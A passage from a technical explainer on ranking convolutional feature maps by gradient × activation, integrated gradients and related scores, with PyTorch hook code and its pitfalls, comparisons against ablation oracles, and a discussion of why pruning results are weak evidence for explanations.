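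The score therefore measures how much a map's estimated effect varies from image to image. Strictly speaking, it no longer estimates the oracle's measure, the change in the loss over the whole dataset. A map that helps on half the images and hurts equally on the other half gets a high score, although to first order removing it would leave the total loss unchanged. Experiments are needed to show whether the score still ranks maps well.

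### A loss instead of a class score

The usual loss for classification is −log p_c, where c is the correct class. Its gradient is the gradient of p_c divided by −p_c, or −(1 − p_c) times the comparison between classes in the earlier formula for the probability gradient. For a single image, ranking the maps by the size of gradient × activation therefore gives the same order for the loss as for the probability of the correct class, but can give a different order for the logit.

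Over many images, the factor 1 − p_c gives the most weight to those the network gets wrong. In the bird network that Molchanov and colleagues tested, the training loss was 0.00461, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 99.5% for the correct species. A few images with larger errors could dominate the score, much as one exceptional case dominated the squared error in Mozer and Smolensky's small network.

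The loss also requires the correct labels, and averaging it over a dataset mixes all the classes. This is suitable for finding which maps the network needs to answer correctly. To find what drives the score for "cat" in one picture, one can use the same derivation with the "cat" logit in place of C, and the sign is then worth keeping.

### The test against 4,224 removals

To test the estimate, Molchanov and colleagues computed the oracle in full. They adapted VGG-16 to photographs of 200 bird species, using nearly 6,000 training images, and it reached 72.2% accuracy on the test images. Then they removed each of the 4,224 maps by itself and recorded the change in the training loss.

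Many maps had almost no effect on the loss, and removing some of them even lowered it slightly. The typical map mattered less in deeper layers, but every layer had some maps that were important relative to the whole network and some that were not. When maps were deleted in a fixed order without retraining, accuracy held up better if deletion started with the maps whose removal changed the loss least in either direction, rather than those whose removal lowered it. The paper therefore compares its estimates with the absolute change in loss.

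The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation. Each of the N maps gets one rank from the oracle and another from the estimate, and d_i is the difference between the two ranks of map i. The correlation is

S = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (N(N² − 1)).

The rank correlation is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. In the three-map example, the plain gradient has a correlation of −1 with ablation, and gradient × activation has −0.5. The example was chosen to make both criteria do badly, and on real networks the agreement with ablation was much better.

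| Network and images | Within layers | Across layers, raw | Across layers, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, birds | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

For the bird network, the within-layer correlation of 0.73 is an average. It was 0.95 in the first layer, fell to 0.54 in the eighth, and rose to 0.77 in the thirteenth and last. Ranking the maps by their mean activation gave an average correlation of 0.56, and ranking them by the size of their filters' weights gave 0.27. Gradient × activation had a higher correlation than both in each of the first twelve layers and tied with mean activation in the last.

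Between layers the raw scores are nearly useless. Part of the reason is probably the division by M. If the input is 224×224 pixels, a map in VGG-16's first layer has 50,176 positions and a map in its last convolutional layer has 196, so the division shrinks the first-layer estimate 256 times as much. Molchanov and colleagues correct the scale by dividing each score by the root of the sum of squares in its layer:

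Θ̂_k = Θ_k / √( Σ_j Θ_j² ).

In the three-map example, the correction turns 0, 2 and 1.5 into 0, 0.8 and 0.6. Any factor shared by a whole layer cancels out. The correction also gives every layer the same total of squared scores, whether or not the layers are equally important. This may happen to help in VGG-16. The early layers have fewer maps to share the total, so each map gets a higher score, and the typical early map was also more important according to the oracle.

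The result for AlexNet on ImageNet is the weakest, and the only one where the network was still doing the task it was originally trained for. Across layers, the unnormalized size of the filter weights had a correlation of 0.67 with the oracle, compared with 0.55 for normalized gradient × activation and 0.72 for Optimal Brain Damage. Perhaps a network adapted to birds or flowers is an easier case, since it still has maps for things that no longer appear in its pictures, and those maps are easy to spot because they are hardly active. The results for mean activation support this guess. Within layers, its correlation with the oracle was 0.57 for AlexNet on birds but only 0.09 on ImageNet.

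### Deeper networks and the placement of the gate

Some of the same researchers later repeated the test on newer networks. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) found that the 2016 score had a correlation of 0.968 with the oracle across the layers of an 11-layer VGG network, but only 0.472 for DenseNet-201 and 0.287 for ResNet-101. The last two have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and combine it with later results. The 2016 normalization treats all layers as equally important, and the 2019 paper reports that this approach fails for networks with skip connections.

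The revised score is the squared gradient of the loss with respect to a gate on each map, and it needs no normalization between layers. Its correlation with the oracle was above 0.93 for all three networks. The correlation depends heavily on whether the gate comes before or after the networks' batch normalization, which rescales each map to a standard mean and spread over a batch of images. In a smaller network, ResNet-18, a gate after this step gave a correlation of 0.955 for the first convolution in each block, compared with 0.275 for a gate before it.

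The low figure makes sense because shrinking a map slightly with the gate before batch normalization has almost no effect. Normalization scales the map back up. Setting the gate to zero, however, destroys the map's information, so the gradient is close to zero even though removing the map matters, as with A1. To describe a ranking precisely for a modern network, one therefore has to state where in the layer the gradient was measured.

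### REACH: ranking filters in a radio receiver

Gradient × activation is still a common choice. *PruneNAS* (Sah, Chhabra and colleagues, 2026) offers it as one of several scores for deciding how many maps to keep in each part of a network. *FedASAP* (2026) uses it to flag filters for possible removal from networks that outline lesions in brain scans.

Ngorima, Helberg and Davel (2026), in *REACH*, use the score for explanation as well as compression. Their network helps a radio receiver in a moving car work out how echoes and motion have distorted a signal. Engineers call this channel estimation, where "channel" means the path of the radio signal, not a feature map. The network has five blocks with 256 filters each, and its convolutions run along one dimension, the 52 frequencies of the signal. Ngorima and colleagues trained it on three simulated radio environments and wanted to know why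 it also worked in three others.

They score filter f in a block by

R_f = (1/(B·L)) Σ_n Σ_l |A_{n,f}(l)| · |∂φ/∂A_{n,f}(l)|,

where n runs over B = 500 frames of signal and l over the L = 52 frequencies. A single frame gives a noisy score that depends on its particular distortion, so they average over 500 frames for each combination of radio environment and noise level. The output φ is the sum of the squares of everything the network predicts, which has the advantage that no correct answers are needed.

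Both choices make the score reflect the effect of removing a filter less closely. The absolute values are inside the average, so opposite effects at different frequencies add up instead of canceling. And φ measures the size of the network's estimate rather than its accuracy, so a filter could be essential for getting the details right but hardly change φ.

Ngorima and colleagues sort the 1,280 filters into three categories. The 305 "universal" filters score in the top quarter of their block in all six environments, the 232 "redundant" filters are consistently in the bottom quarter, and the remaining 743 are "environment-specific".

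Because the cutoffs are at the top and bottom quarter, neither the universal nor the redundant category can exceed 320 filters, and even a network in which every filter was indispensable would have a bottom quarter. The count of 305 out of a possible 320 shows that the highest-scoring filters are nearly the same across environments, but not that about a quarter of the filters are essential. The name "environment-specific" is also doubtful, since most of these filters may have middling scores everywhere. The rankings for different environments have an average Spearman correlation of 0.96, so probably few filters matter much more in one environment than in the others.

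That agreement is the most informative result. It is consistent with the network using the same filters in unfamiliar environments as in familiar ones. The evidence would be stronger if removing the high-scoring filters had also done similar damage in all six environments.

The compression results can't fill this gap, because Ngorima and colleagues trained narrower networks from scratch instead of deleting the low-scoring filters from the trained network. They used the ranking only to suggest a width of about 210 filters per block, the number left after excluding the redundant ones. A network of that width had 32.3% fewer parameters, and its error was 0.16 decibels higher, which is less than the variation between training runs. The largest reduction that kept the loss of accuracy below 1 decibel was 60.2% of the parameters, at a width of 160, which raised the error by 0.58 decibels, or about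 14%. They found this width by trying several sizes, without using the ranking.

They explain that removing filters from one path in a block would leave that path's output with the wrong shape to be added to the skip connection. That is a good reason not to compress the network this way, but they could have tested the ranking by setting the filters' outputs to zero, which leaves the shape unchanged.

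### Why good compression is weak evidence for an explanation

Even when researchers delete the maps a ranking selects, the smaller network's success is weaker evidence for the ranking than it seems, because training between removals can compensate for the ranking's mistakes by adjusting the remaining maps. When Molchanov and colleagues pruned AlexNet on ImageNet, their score beat random deletion by 1 to 10 percentage points for the same number of maps, but by no more than 4 points for the same amount of computation. More training between removals improved both methods considerably. Sah and colleagues also note that random pruning is competitive in some settings.

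Pruning also depends mostly on the bottom of the ranking, while an explanation usually concerns the top, and the two ends may reflect different things. Molchanov and colleagues found that, among the lowest-scoring tenth of maps in the bird network, the score followed the activation much more closely than the gradient. A pruning method that looks gradient-based may therefore work largely because it finds maps that are barely active. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) reports that a language model pruned by activation alone scored 58.2 on a set of math problems, compared with 46.3 when pruned by activation × gradient.

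A more basic difficulty is that a map can matter to a prediction and still be easy to replace. If two maps both detect a bird's beak, pruning can safely delete one of them, but an explanation that leaves out the beak is wrong. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (Safaai, Landau and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely each map's average activation tracked the margin between the correct class and its strongest competitor, and how much of the variation in its input the map captured, in three kinds of image network. The paper combines captured variation with the map's overlap with other maps in the layer to judge how replaceable it is. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the two measurements averaged 0.012, so they were practically unrelated. Measures of replaceability were the more reliable guide to which maps a network could lose.

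The comparison with the oracle avoids the problem of retraining because it checks the ranking on the network as it stands. It is the best evidence from this period that gradient × activation tracks the actual effect of removing a map. But the oracle, too, removes one map at a time, so it gives a low rank to each of two duplicates. And the correlation of 0.73 is for the loss over a whole training set of birds, so it doesn't measure how well gradient × activation would rank maps by their effect on the score of one species in one photograph.

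## Capturing activations and gradients with framework hooks

Every score described so far uses the activations A of a layer, the gradient ∂y/∂A, or both. A deep-learning framework computes both, but by default a forward pass returns only the network's final output, and a backward pass stores gradients only for the parameters and for inputs that the user has marked. The usual way to get A and ∂y/∂A is with a hook, a user function that the framework calls when a layer runs forward or when a gradient passes backward. The code is short, but several mistakes in it produce a plausible ranking and no error message.

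### Graphs with named tensors and graphs built during the run

To apply the chain rule, a framework needs a graph of the operations that led from the input to the output. In Theano and early TensorFlow, users defined the whole graph before running an image through it. Every hidden tensor (an array of numbers) was a permanent node in that graph, so users could get its gradient without hooks. A TensorFlow user could look up a node by a name such as "conv5_3/Relu:0" and request its gradient with `tf.gradients(score, node)`. A Theano user passed the hidden variable itself to `theano.grad`.

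PyTorch, the framework used in the examples below, records the graph while the network runs. According to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, it builds the graph from scratch every time, so ordinary Python loops and conditions can change the graph's shape from one run to the next. (Red Hat (2026) calls the older, static kind "tape-based", which is confusing, because current TensorFlow uses the word "tape" for a recorder of operations as they run.)

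In PyTorch, the hidden activations are local variables inside the network's code and can't be accessed once that code has finished. The graph remains, and ezyang (2026) notes in *Autograd and Mutation* that it can be traversed from Python. But its nodes are named after operations, such as PowBackward0, so none is labelled "last convolutional layer".

PyTorch also computes gradients at hidden tensors in order to reach the parameters, but by default it doesn't store them. Silver demonstrates this in *Understanding requires_grad, retain_grad, Leaf, and Non-leaf Tensors* with a single layer of two units. After the backward pass, the stored gradient for the hidden tensor z is `None`, and PyTorch prints a warning. When Silver sets z to retain its gradient beforehand, the same pass stores a gradient of 3 for each unit.

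### A program that ranks 512 maps

The following program ranks the maps in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 for one image. The variable `image` holds a preprocessed picture as a 1×3×224×224 tensor, and 281 is the index of "tabby cat" among the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

```python
import torch
from torchvision.models import vgg16, VGG16_Weights

model = vgg16(weights=VGG16_Weights.DEFAULT).eval()
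layer = model.features[29]             # ReLU after the last convolution
stored = {}

def keep(module, args, output):
    stored["A"] = output               # still attached to the graph

handle = layer.register_forward_hook(keep)
try:
    logits = model(image)
finally:
    handle.remove()

A = stored["A"]                        # 1 x 512 x 14 x 14
y = logits[0, 281]                     # one logit
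(grad,) = torch.autograd.grad(y, A)    # same shape as A
scores = (grad * A).sum(dim=(2, 3))[0].detach()
order = scores.argsort(descending=True)
```

`register_forward_hook` attaches the function `keep` to the layer and returns a handle for removing it later. After PyTorch computes the layer's output, it calls `keep` with the layer, its inputs and that output. The function stores the output and returns nothing, so PyTorch passes the output on unchanged. The `finally` clause removes the hook even if the run fails.

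The next lines choose the output y and compute the gradient. `torch.autograd.grad(y, A)` works backward from the logit only as far as A and returns the gradient without storing anything on the parameters. The more familiar `y.backward()` adds to every parameter's stored gradient. Fleuret's *Visualizing the processing in the input* gives this side effect as a reason to prefer `torch.autograd.grad`. The side effect matters most when ranking maps during training, because the leftover gradients would be included in the next update.

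The last two lines score each map by gradient × activation, summed over positions, and sort the maps by score. Replacing the scoring line with `grad.mean(dim=(2, 3))[0]` gives the Grad-CAM weights. Setting y to `logits[0, 281] - logits[0, 207]` ranks the maps by how they affect the score for a tabby relative to a golden retriever (class 207).

PyTorch frees the graph behind y after this call, so a second gradient from the same run needs `retain_graph=True` in the first call. The output y should be a single number because, according to PyTorch's *torch.autograd.grad*, the function returns the sum of the gradients of all the outputs it receives. For a batch of images, y can be the sum of each image's own logit. One call then gives every image its own gradient, since an image's maps normally affect only its own logits.

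### retain_grad, tensor hooks and module backward hooks

There are three common alternatives to `torch.autograd.grad`, and all of them use `y.backward()`.

The simplest way to capture a feature map's gradient is to call `output.retain_grad()` inside the forward hook. After the backward pass, the gradient is in `A.grad`, where `A` is the saved output. *Getting Intermediate Relevance*, a guide to the PyTorch attribution library Zennit, combines a forward hook with `retain_grad`. Gradients accumulate, so a second backward pass through the same tensor adds to the first gradient instead of replacing it.

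Another option is to register a hook on the tensor with `output.register_hook(f)`. PyTorch calls `f` with the tensor's gradient as soon as it has computed it. If `f` reduces the gradient to one number per map, the full gradient doesn't have to stay in memory, which helps when ranking many layers at once. `f` can also return a different gradient, which PyTorch then uses for the rest of the backward pass. This is useful for methods that modify the backward pass, but returning a value by accident will corrupt the gradients of all earlier layers.

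The remaining option is a hook on the layer itself, `layer.register_full_backward_hook(f)`. The function `f` receives the gradients at the layer's inputs and at its outputs, and ranking the layer's maps requires those at the outputs. Mixing them up often causes an error because the shapes differ. In VGG-16, however, the last convolution's input and output both have 512 maps of 14×14, so using the input gradients raises no error and ranks the previous layer's maps instead.

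### Why PyTorch replaced the first module backward hook

The word "full" in the name distinguishes this hook from an older one, `register_backward_hook`, that often gave wrong results. *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, a set of notes on PyTorch's developer forum, explains that the older hook found the last operation that had produced the module's output and reported the gradients at that operation's inputs and outputs. These are also the module's input and output gradients if the module is a single operation, such as a convolution, but if it consists of several, the reported input gradients come from inside the module. For a block of three convolutions ending in a ReLU, the "input gradient" would be the gradient just before that ReLU. The notes also list the linear layer among the modules for which the older hook failed.

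With the replacement, PyTorch passes the module's inputs and outputs through separate identity operations when the module runs. Each operation adds a node to the graph. During the backward pass, the node at the module's output records the gradients there, and the node at its input records the gradients there and then calls the user's function with both sets.

The old hook is still common in teaching material. For example, a notebook by fastai, an organization that teaches deep learning, uses it to compute Grad-CAM. The result should still be right because the notebook uses only the gradient at the output and its module returns a single tensor, so the last operation's output is also the module's output. The same code would not be reliable for reading input gradients.

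### Detached tensors and missing graphs

Many examples store `output.detach().clone()`, which copies the values into a tensor that is detached from the computation graph. This is good practice for viewing activations, but PyTorch raises an error if the stored tensor is passed to `torch.autograd.grad` as an input, because it doesn't require a gradient.

Following the error messages can then hide the failure instead of fixing it. Marking the detached copy as requiring a gradient produces a different error, which says that the copy was not used to compute y and suggests the option `allow_unused=True`. With that option the gradient is returned as `None`, and adding `materialize_grads=True` replaces `None` with zeros. The program now runs, but every map has a score of zero, so the sort returns an arbitrary order. The fix is to store the output without detaching it and detach only the final scores.

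Running the network inside `torch.no_grad()` or `torch.inference_mode()` also fails, because PyTorch doesn't record the graph in either mode. Freezing all the parameters has the same effect unless the picture itself requires a gradient. The program's call to `.eval()` only changes how certain layers behave and doesn't switch off gradients.

A missing entry in `stored` usually means the hook never ran. PyTorch runs a module's hooks when the code calls `layer(x)`, but not when it calls `layer.forward(x)`. If the code applies ReLU as a function, `F.relu(x)`, there is no module to attach a hook to.

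### A ReLU that overwrites its input

To save memory, many networks use a ReLU that overwrites its input with its result. A hook on the preceding convolution stores its output, but the ReLU then replaces the values in that tensor. PyTorch also updates the tensor's place in the graph. As ezyang explains, after an in-place operation no tensor holds the earlier value, although the graph still includes the step that produced it.

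The result then depends on the method. The table applies to a hook on a convolution that is followed by an in-place ReLU.

| Method | Gradient it gives |
|---|---|
| Stored tensor with `torch.autograd.grad` | after the ReLU |
| `retain_grad` in the forward hook | after the ReLU |
| Tensor hook registered in the forward hook | before the ReLU |
| Full backward hook on the convolution | none, because the run stops with an error |

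The error in the last row occurs because the module's output is now a view, a second tensor that shares the first one's memory, and PyTorch does not allow code to overwrite it. The documentation of Deepchecks, a testing library whose models inherit the method from PyTorch, includes the warning. Setting `inplace=False` on every ReLU fixes the problem for all four methods but uses some extra memory.

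Placing the hook before or after the ReLU changes some scores but not others. In the three-map example, the mean gradients after the ReLU are 0, 0.5 and 0.75. If the three zeros in A3 came from negative numbers, the ReLU blocks the gradient at those positions, so the gradient before the ReLU is 0 there. The mean for A3 then falls to 0.75/4, or about 0.19, and A2 moves into first place. Gradient × activation doesn't change. Where the ReLU is off, the product is zero before it because the gradient is zero, and zero after it because the activation is zero.

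That holds only if the activations and gradients come from the same side of the ReLU. If the hook clones the convolution's output and the gradient comes from `retain_grad`, the activations are from before the ReLU and the gradients are from after it. With values of [−1, −2; −3, 2] before the ReLU, A3 would get 0.75 × (−4) = −3 instead of 1.5, which looks like strong evidence against the class.

In torchvision's common ResNets, each block normalizes the output of its last convolution, adds the skip connection to the normalized tensor in place, and then applies an in-place ReLU. A hook on the block's last normalization layer therefore stores a tensor that ends up holding the whole block's output, including the skip connection's contribution.

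PyTorch does catch one kind of overwriting. Each tensor has a version number that goes up whenever an operation changes it in place. If the backward pass needs a saved tensor whose version has changed, PyTorch raises an error. This check guards against incorrect gradients, but it doesn't verify that a gradient belongs to the point in the network the user assumes.

### Modules that run twice

A network can use the same module several times. The smaller torchvision ResNets apply a single ReLU module twice in each block, and the larger ones three times. PyTorch calls the hook each time, so the program above would keep only the maps from the last call. Appending the outputs to a list keeps them all, and the length of the list shows whether the module ran more often than expected.

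### Batch normalization in training mode

In training mode, batch normalization computes each map's mean and standard deviation from the current batch, while in evaluation mode it uses fixed values from training. Without a call to `.eval()`, each image's score therefore depends on the other images in the batch. Since `torch.autograd.grad` sums gradients over outputs, the gradient at one image's maps then includes the effect of those maps on the other images' scores.

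With a single image the result is worse. Suppose the hook is on a convolution and batch normalization follows directly. Adding the same amount to every activation of a map has no effect on the output, because the normalization subtracts it again. The rate of change in that direction is the sum of the gradient over the map, so

Σ_{i,j} ∂y/∂A_k(i, j) = 0

for every map k. All the Grad-CAM weights are zero, and sorting them sorts rounding errors. Summed gradient × activation comes out almost zero as well, for the same reason that a gate before batch normalization gave Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues poor rankings.

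Training mode also updates the layer's stored averages each time the network runs, so processing some images changes the network's later outputs in evaluation mode. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, gives a different ranking on every run.

### Hooks left in place

A hook stays attached until it is removed. If a notebook cell registers a hook, running the cell five times registers five hooks, and all of them run from then on. fastai warns that forgotten hooks can leak memory, and it wraps hooks in a Python context manager that removes them when the block ends.

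Removing the hook still leaves the stored tensor A attached to the graph. Because the backward pass stopped at A, PyTorch hasn't released what it saved for the layers before A, which make up most of VGG-16. A loop that collects A for a thousand images will probably run out of memory. Collecting only the 512 detached scores avoids this.

### Compiled models

`torch.compile` translates a PyTorch model into faster code the first time it runs. Constable (2023), in *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support*, a page last updated in January 2026, states that forward hooks should work if the user installs them before compiling and never changes them. By default, the compiled program doesn't check whether anyone has added or removed hooks since. Setting `torch._dynamo.config.skip_nnmodule_hook_guards` to `False` turns the check on, and the model then recompiles after a change, but it also runs more slowly. (In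 an older version of the page, *PyTorch 2.0 nn.Module Support*, Constable describes this check as always present, so advice from that period may no longer apply.)

The program above adds and removes a hook for every image, which the default doesn't support. An ablation loop on a compiled model could keep deleting the first map while the user believes it has gone through all 512.

Compilation also complicates capturing gradients at hidden tensors. Compiled code runs in segments, and each segment produces all of its gradients at once, so backward hooks on a series of modules tend to fire together at the end. If A lies inside a segment, PyTorch may no longer have a separate step from A to the logit that it can differentiate. According to Constable, hooks on convolutions currently force a break between segments, which may avoid the problem but slows the model down. In *Hooks, dynamo, and unsupported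 builtins*, a thread on PyTorch's user forum, one user keeps hooks out of the compiler by marking them with `torch._dynamo.disable`, which also causes a break.

The easiest solution is to rank maps on the original model. `fast = torch.compile(model)` leaves `model` uncompiled, with the same weights, and ranking rarely needs the extra speed of compilation.

### Removing maps with the same hook

If a forward hook returns a value, PyTorch uses it in place of the layer's output, as the documentation of Deepchecks also notes. A hook can therefore perform the ablation that tests the ranking:

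```python
def remove_map(k):
    def hook(module, args, output):
        output = output.clone()
        output[:, k] = 0
        return output
    return hook

drops = []
for k in range(512):
    handle = layer.register_forward_hook(remove_map(k))
    with torch.no_grad():
        drops.append((y - model(image)[0, 281]).item())
    handle.remove()
```

The list `drops` contains the fall in the logit when each map is set to zero, and its rank correlation with `scores` measures how closely the gradient ranking matches the ablation ranking on this image. The clone keeps the hook from overwriting the stored tensor A or anything that shares its memory. Replacing 0 with the map's average over a dataset gives mean ablation.

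The hook's position affects what zeroing a map does. If batch normalization with mean μ, standard deviation σ, scale γ and shift β follows the layer, it turns a map of zeros into a map filled with β − γμ/σ, which need not be zero. In a ResNet, zeroing a map before the skip connection is added leaves the skip connection's contribution in place. Placing the hook after the normalization, the addition and the ReLU avoids both problems.

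The same hook can also check the gradient if it adds 0.01 to every activation of map k instead of setting them to zero. The logit should change by about 0.01 times the sum of the gradient over that map. For A2 in the three-map example, the sum is 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the logit rises by 0.02. A clear mismatch on several maps points to one of the mistakes above, such as taking the gradient from the wrong side of a ReLU. Small mismatches are normal, because the change may switch a later ReLU on or off, and very small steps are lost to rounding.

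### TensorFlow, JAX and Captum

Current TensorFlow also runs operations immediately, and records them on an object called `tf.GradientTape`. The usual approach in Keras, its high-level interface, is to build a second model that shares the layers of the first but has two outputs, the maps and the class scores:

```python
both = tf.keras.Model(model.inputs, [layer.output, model.output])
with tf.GradientTape() as tape:
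    tape.watch(image)
    A, scores = both(image)
    y = scores[:, 281]
grad = tape.gradient(y, A)
```

The model now returns the hidden maps as an output, so no hook is needed. The tape tracks trainable parameters automatically, and `tape.watch(image)` makes it record the operations even if the model is frozen. If no path connects A to y, the tape returns `None` without raising an error. The image networks that come with Keras end in a softmax by default, so this code would differentiate a probability. Loading the network with `classifier_activation=None` makes it return logits instead.

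JAX differentiates functions and has no layers to attach hooks to. `jax.grad(f)` returns a new function that computes the gradient of f with respect to its argument. To get the gradient at a hidden layer, one splits the network there into two functions, the h and g of the mathematical definition. Then `A = h(image)` gives the maps and `jax.grad(g)(A)` gives the gradient, as long as g returns a single number.

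Splitting a large network by hand is tedious. Flax, a library for building networks in JAX, avoids this with a method called `perturb`, which adds a variable ε, equal to zero, to a hidden tensor A. This doesn't change the output, and the gradient with respect to ε equals the gradient with respect to A because the rest of the network receives only the sum A + ε.

Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch, manages the hooks itself. `LayerGradientXActivation(model, layer).attribute(image, target=281)` returns each activation multiplied by its gradient, and summing over positions gives the same scores as the program above. `LayerGradCam` is less suitable for ranking because by default it adds the weighted maps into a single heatmap. Setting `attr_dim_summation=False` keeps them separate. `LayerConductance` adds up gradients along a path of inputs instead of using the gradient at a single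 input. `LayerFeatureAblation` removes each activation separately unless the user supplies a mask that groups them. Without a mask that groups activations by map, the layer in the example would need 100,352 removals instead of 512.

A library such as Captum shortens the code, but the user still has to choose the layer and the output. Captum selects the "target" from whatever the model returns, whether logits or probabilities. Hooking an in-place ReLU or a reused module can cause errors in Captum's methods, just as in handwritten code.

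### What a gradient costs compared with ablation

Ranking by gradient takes one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at the layer of interest. Going backward through a convolution takes about as much arithmetic as going forward if the gradients for its weights aren't computed. The total arithmetic is therefore at most about that of two forward passes, even if `torch.autograd.grad` returns the gradients for all the layers in one call. The backward pass needs more memory, because PyTorch must keep intermediate results that it could otherwise discard.

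Testing the removal of each of VGG-16's 4,224 feature maps takes 4,224 full forward passes per image if every pass starts from the input. But removing a map doesn't affect earlier layers, so one can save the maps and rerun only the later layers. For a 224×224 image, this reduces the multiplications to the equivalent of about 1,100 full passes, still several hundred times as many as the gradient requires.

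Ablation takes much less computation when only the last convolutional layer is ranked. Only pooling and three densely connected layers follow it, and they account for less than 1% of the network's multiplications. Rerunning them 512 times takes about as much computation as four full forward passes. Networks where only average pooling and one linear layer follow need even less, and in them gradient × activation for a logit equals the ablation effect exactly. Many people rank only this last layer, and speed is a poor reason for them to estimate the effect instead of measuring it.

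Ablating every filter in a network, one at a time, may even be practical. The radio network that Ngorima and colleagues studied has 1,280 ranked filters and needs about 0.67 billion operations per frame. Ablating each filter for 500 frames would take 640,000 passes, or roughly 430 trillion operations, while computing the gradients for the same frames takes less than one trillion. A graphics processor sustaining one trillion operations per second, well below what current models can reach, would finish the ablations in about seven minutes for each combination of radio environment and noise level. The gradient is the practical choice when there are thousands of images or when the ranking has to be repeated during pruning, and ablation on a small sample of the images can show how reliable the gradient ranking is.

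## 2018: adding up gradients along a path

Gradient × activation estimates the effect of removing a map, but it takes the gradient at only one point, the network's activations on the given picture. This is why it misses A1 in the three-map example. In 2018 three groups worked on scores that combine gradients from many points. One group averaged the gradient over a collection of images, another added up gradients as the picture faded in from black, and the third found an efficient way to compute that sum.

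Saturation also occurs outside constructed examples. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) faded photographs in from black and recorded the output of Inception V4, a network trained on ImageNet. The output for the correct class climbed while the picture was still faint and then barely changed, so the gradient at the full picture comes from the flat part of the curve. Sundararajan and colleagues had already formalized this problem with an axiom called sensitivity, which the gradient at a single point can violate. It states that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and the network's outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score.

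### Internal influence: averaging over a distribution

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, ask the user to make three choices. The slice is the place where one cuts the network into h, which runs from the image x to a hidden layer z, and g, which runs from there to the output. The quantity of interest is the output to explain. The distribution of interest, P, says which images the explanation should cover. The internal influence of unit j is then the average gradient,

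χ_j = ∫ ∂g/∂z_j (h(x)) · P(x) dx.

If P contains a single image, this is the ordinary gradient. If P contains the images of one class, this is the class gradient that Lo and colleagues had defined three years earlier, without the norm they then applied to it.

The quantity of interest can be the difference between two class outputs, f_i − f_j, to explain why the network chooses class i rather than class j. Leino and colleagues applied this to pictures of sports cars, using a middle convolutional layer of VGG-16. When they ranked the maps by influence on the "sports car" output alone, the two most influential maps responded to a wheel and to the side of the car. When they used "sports car" minus "convertible", the most influential map usually responded to the car's top, which a convertible lacks, whereas both have wheels. They showed only a handful of pictures, but these illustrate how much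 the choice of output can change a ranking.

Leino and colleagues also derive their measure from axioms. In a linear model, the influence of an input must equal its coefficient. Two functions with the same slope at every image in P must give the input the same influence. If P is a mixture of distributions, the influence must be the matching mixture. Only the average gradient satisfies all three axioms. At a single image, the second axiom allows the network to be replaced with a linear function of the same slope, and the first axiom determines that function's influence. The third axiom extends the result to any set of images. Two further axioms extend the measure to hidden units. The result depends mostly on the first axiom, which equates importance with sensitivity. A measure of contribution would instead use the coefficient times the input's value.

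The second axiom is useful in practice because it makes the measure depend only on how the network behaves on images from P, not on artificial inputs where its behavior may be erratic.

To test the ranking, Leino and colleagues built "class experts" from VGG-16. They ranked the 4,096 units of its first fully connected layer by influence on one class, kept those with the most positive and the most negative influence, and set the rest to zero. Recall is the share of a class's pictures that a classifier correctly identifies.

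| Class | Original network | Expert chosen by influence | Expert chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Precision was 1.0 throughout, so the experts produced no false positives. The best experts used less than a quarter of the units, and about 1% could be enough to match the original network. Experts chosen by activation needed at least half.

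The comparison with activation is more informative than the rise in recall alone, because deleting units that mainly serve the other 999 classes could raise recall under many selection rules. Leino and colleagues also picked the numbers of units that gave the best recall, which inflates recall for both kinds of expert. Each unit is a single number in a fully connected layer, not a feature map. When Leino and colleagues switched off units in that layer in order of influence, the output fell almost as fast with a ranking averaged over a class as with a separate ranking for each image. This supports ranking by class, at least that late in the network.

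Averaging the gradient over images can still miss the effect of a saturated map. If A1 is above its cap on every image of a class, its average gradient is zero. Finding its effect requires inputs where A1 is weaker.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues had done this for pixels in 2017. They choose a baseline x′, such as a black image, and move in a straight line from x′ to the actual image x. Integrated gradients give pixel i the score

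IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

which is the pixel's total change times its average gradient along the way. The scores satisfy completeness, meaning that they add up to the whole change in the output:

Σ_i IG_i = F(x) − F(x′).

This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each small step, the output changes by each pixel's gradient times that pixel's change, summed over all pixels, and the integral adds up these changes.

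The same formula works on feature maps if one treats the layer as the input to the rest of the network. In the three-map example, the baseline is all-zero maps, and the activations scale up from it together. The average gradient for A1 is again 0.75, so its score is 4 × 0.75 = 3. A2 gets 4 × 0.5 = 2, and A3 gets 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. The scores match the ablation effects and sum to 6.5, the full class score.

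When units interact, the scores can differ from the ablation effects, and sometimes the integrated scores are the better measure. In the earlier example of two inputs whose sum is capped at 1, removing either input alone does not change the output, while integrated gradients assign 0.5 to each.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over m points. With one step, taken at the actual image, A1 gets 0. With 10 steps it gets 2.8, and with 50 it gets 2.96. Cui and Fan (2026) point out in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* that gradient × activation is the one-step version with a baseline of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, and they advise checking the sum against F(x) − F(x′).

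### Conductance from the chain rule

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, keep the path in the space of images and ask how much of the pixels' credit flows through each hidden unit. Let a_j be the units of one layer. By the chain rule, a pixel's gradient is a sum over those units,

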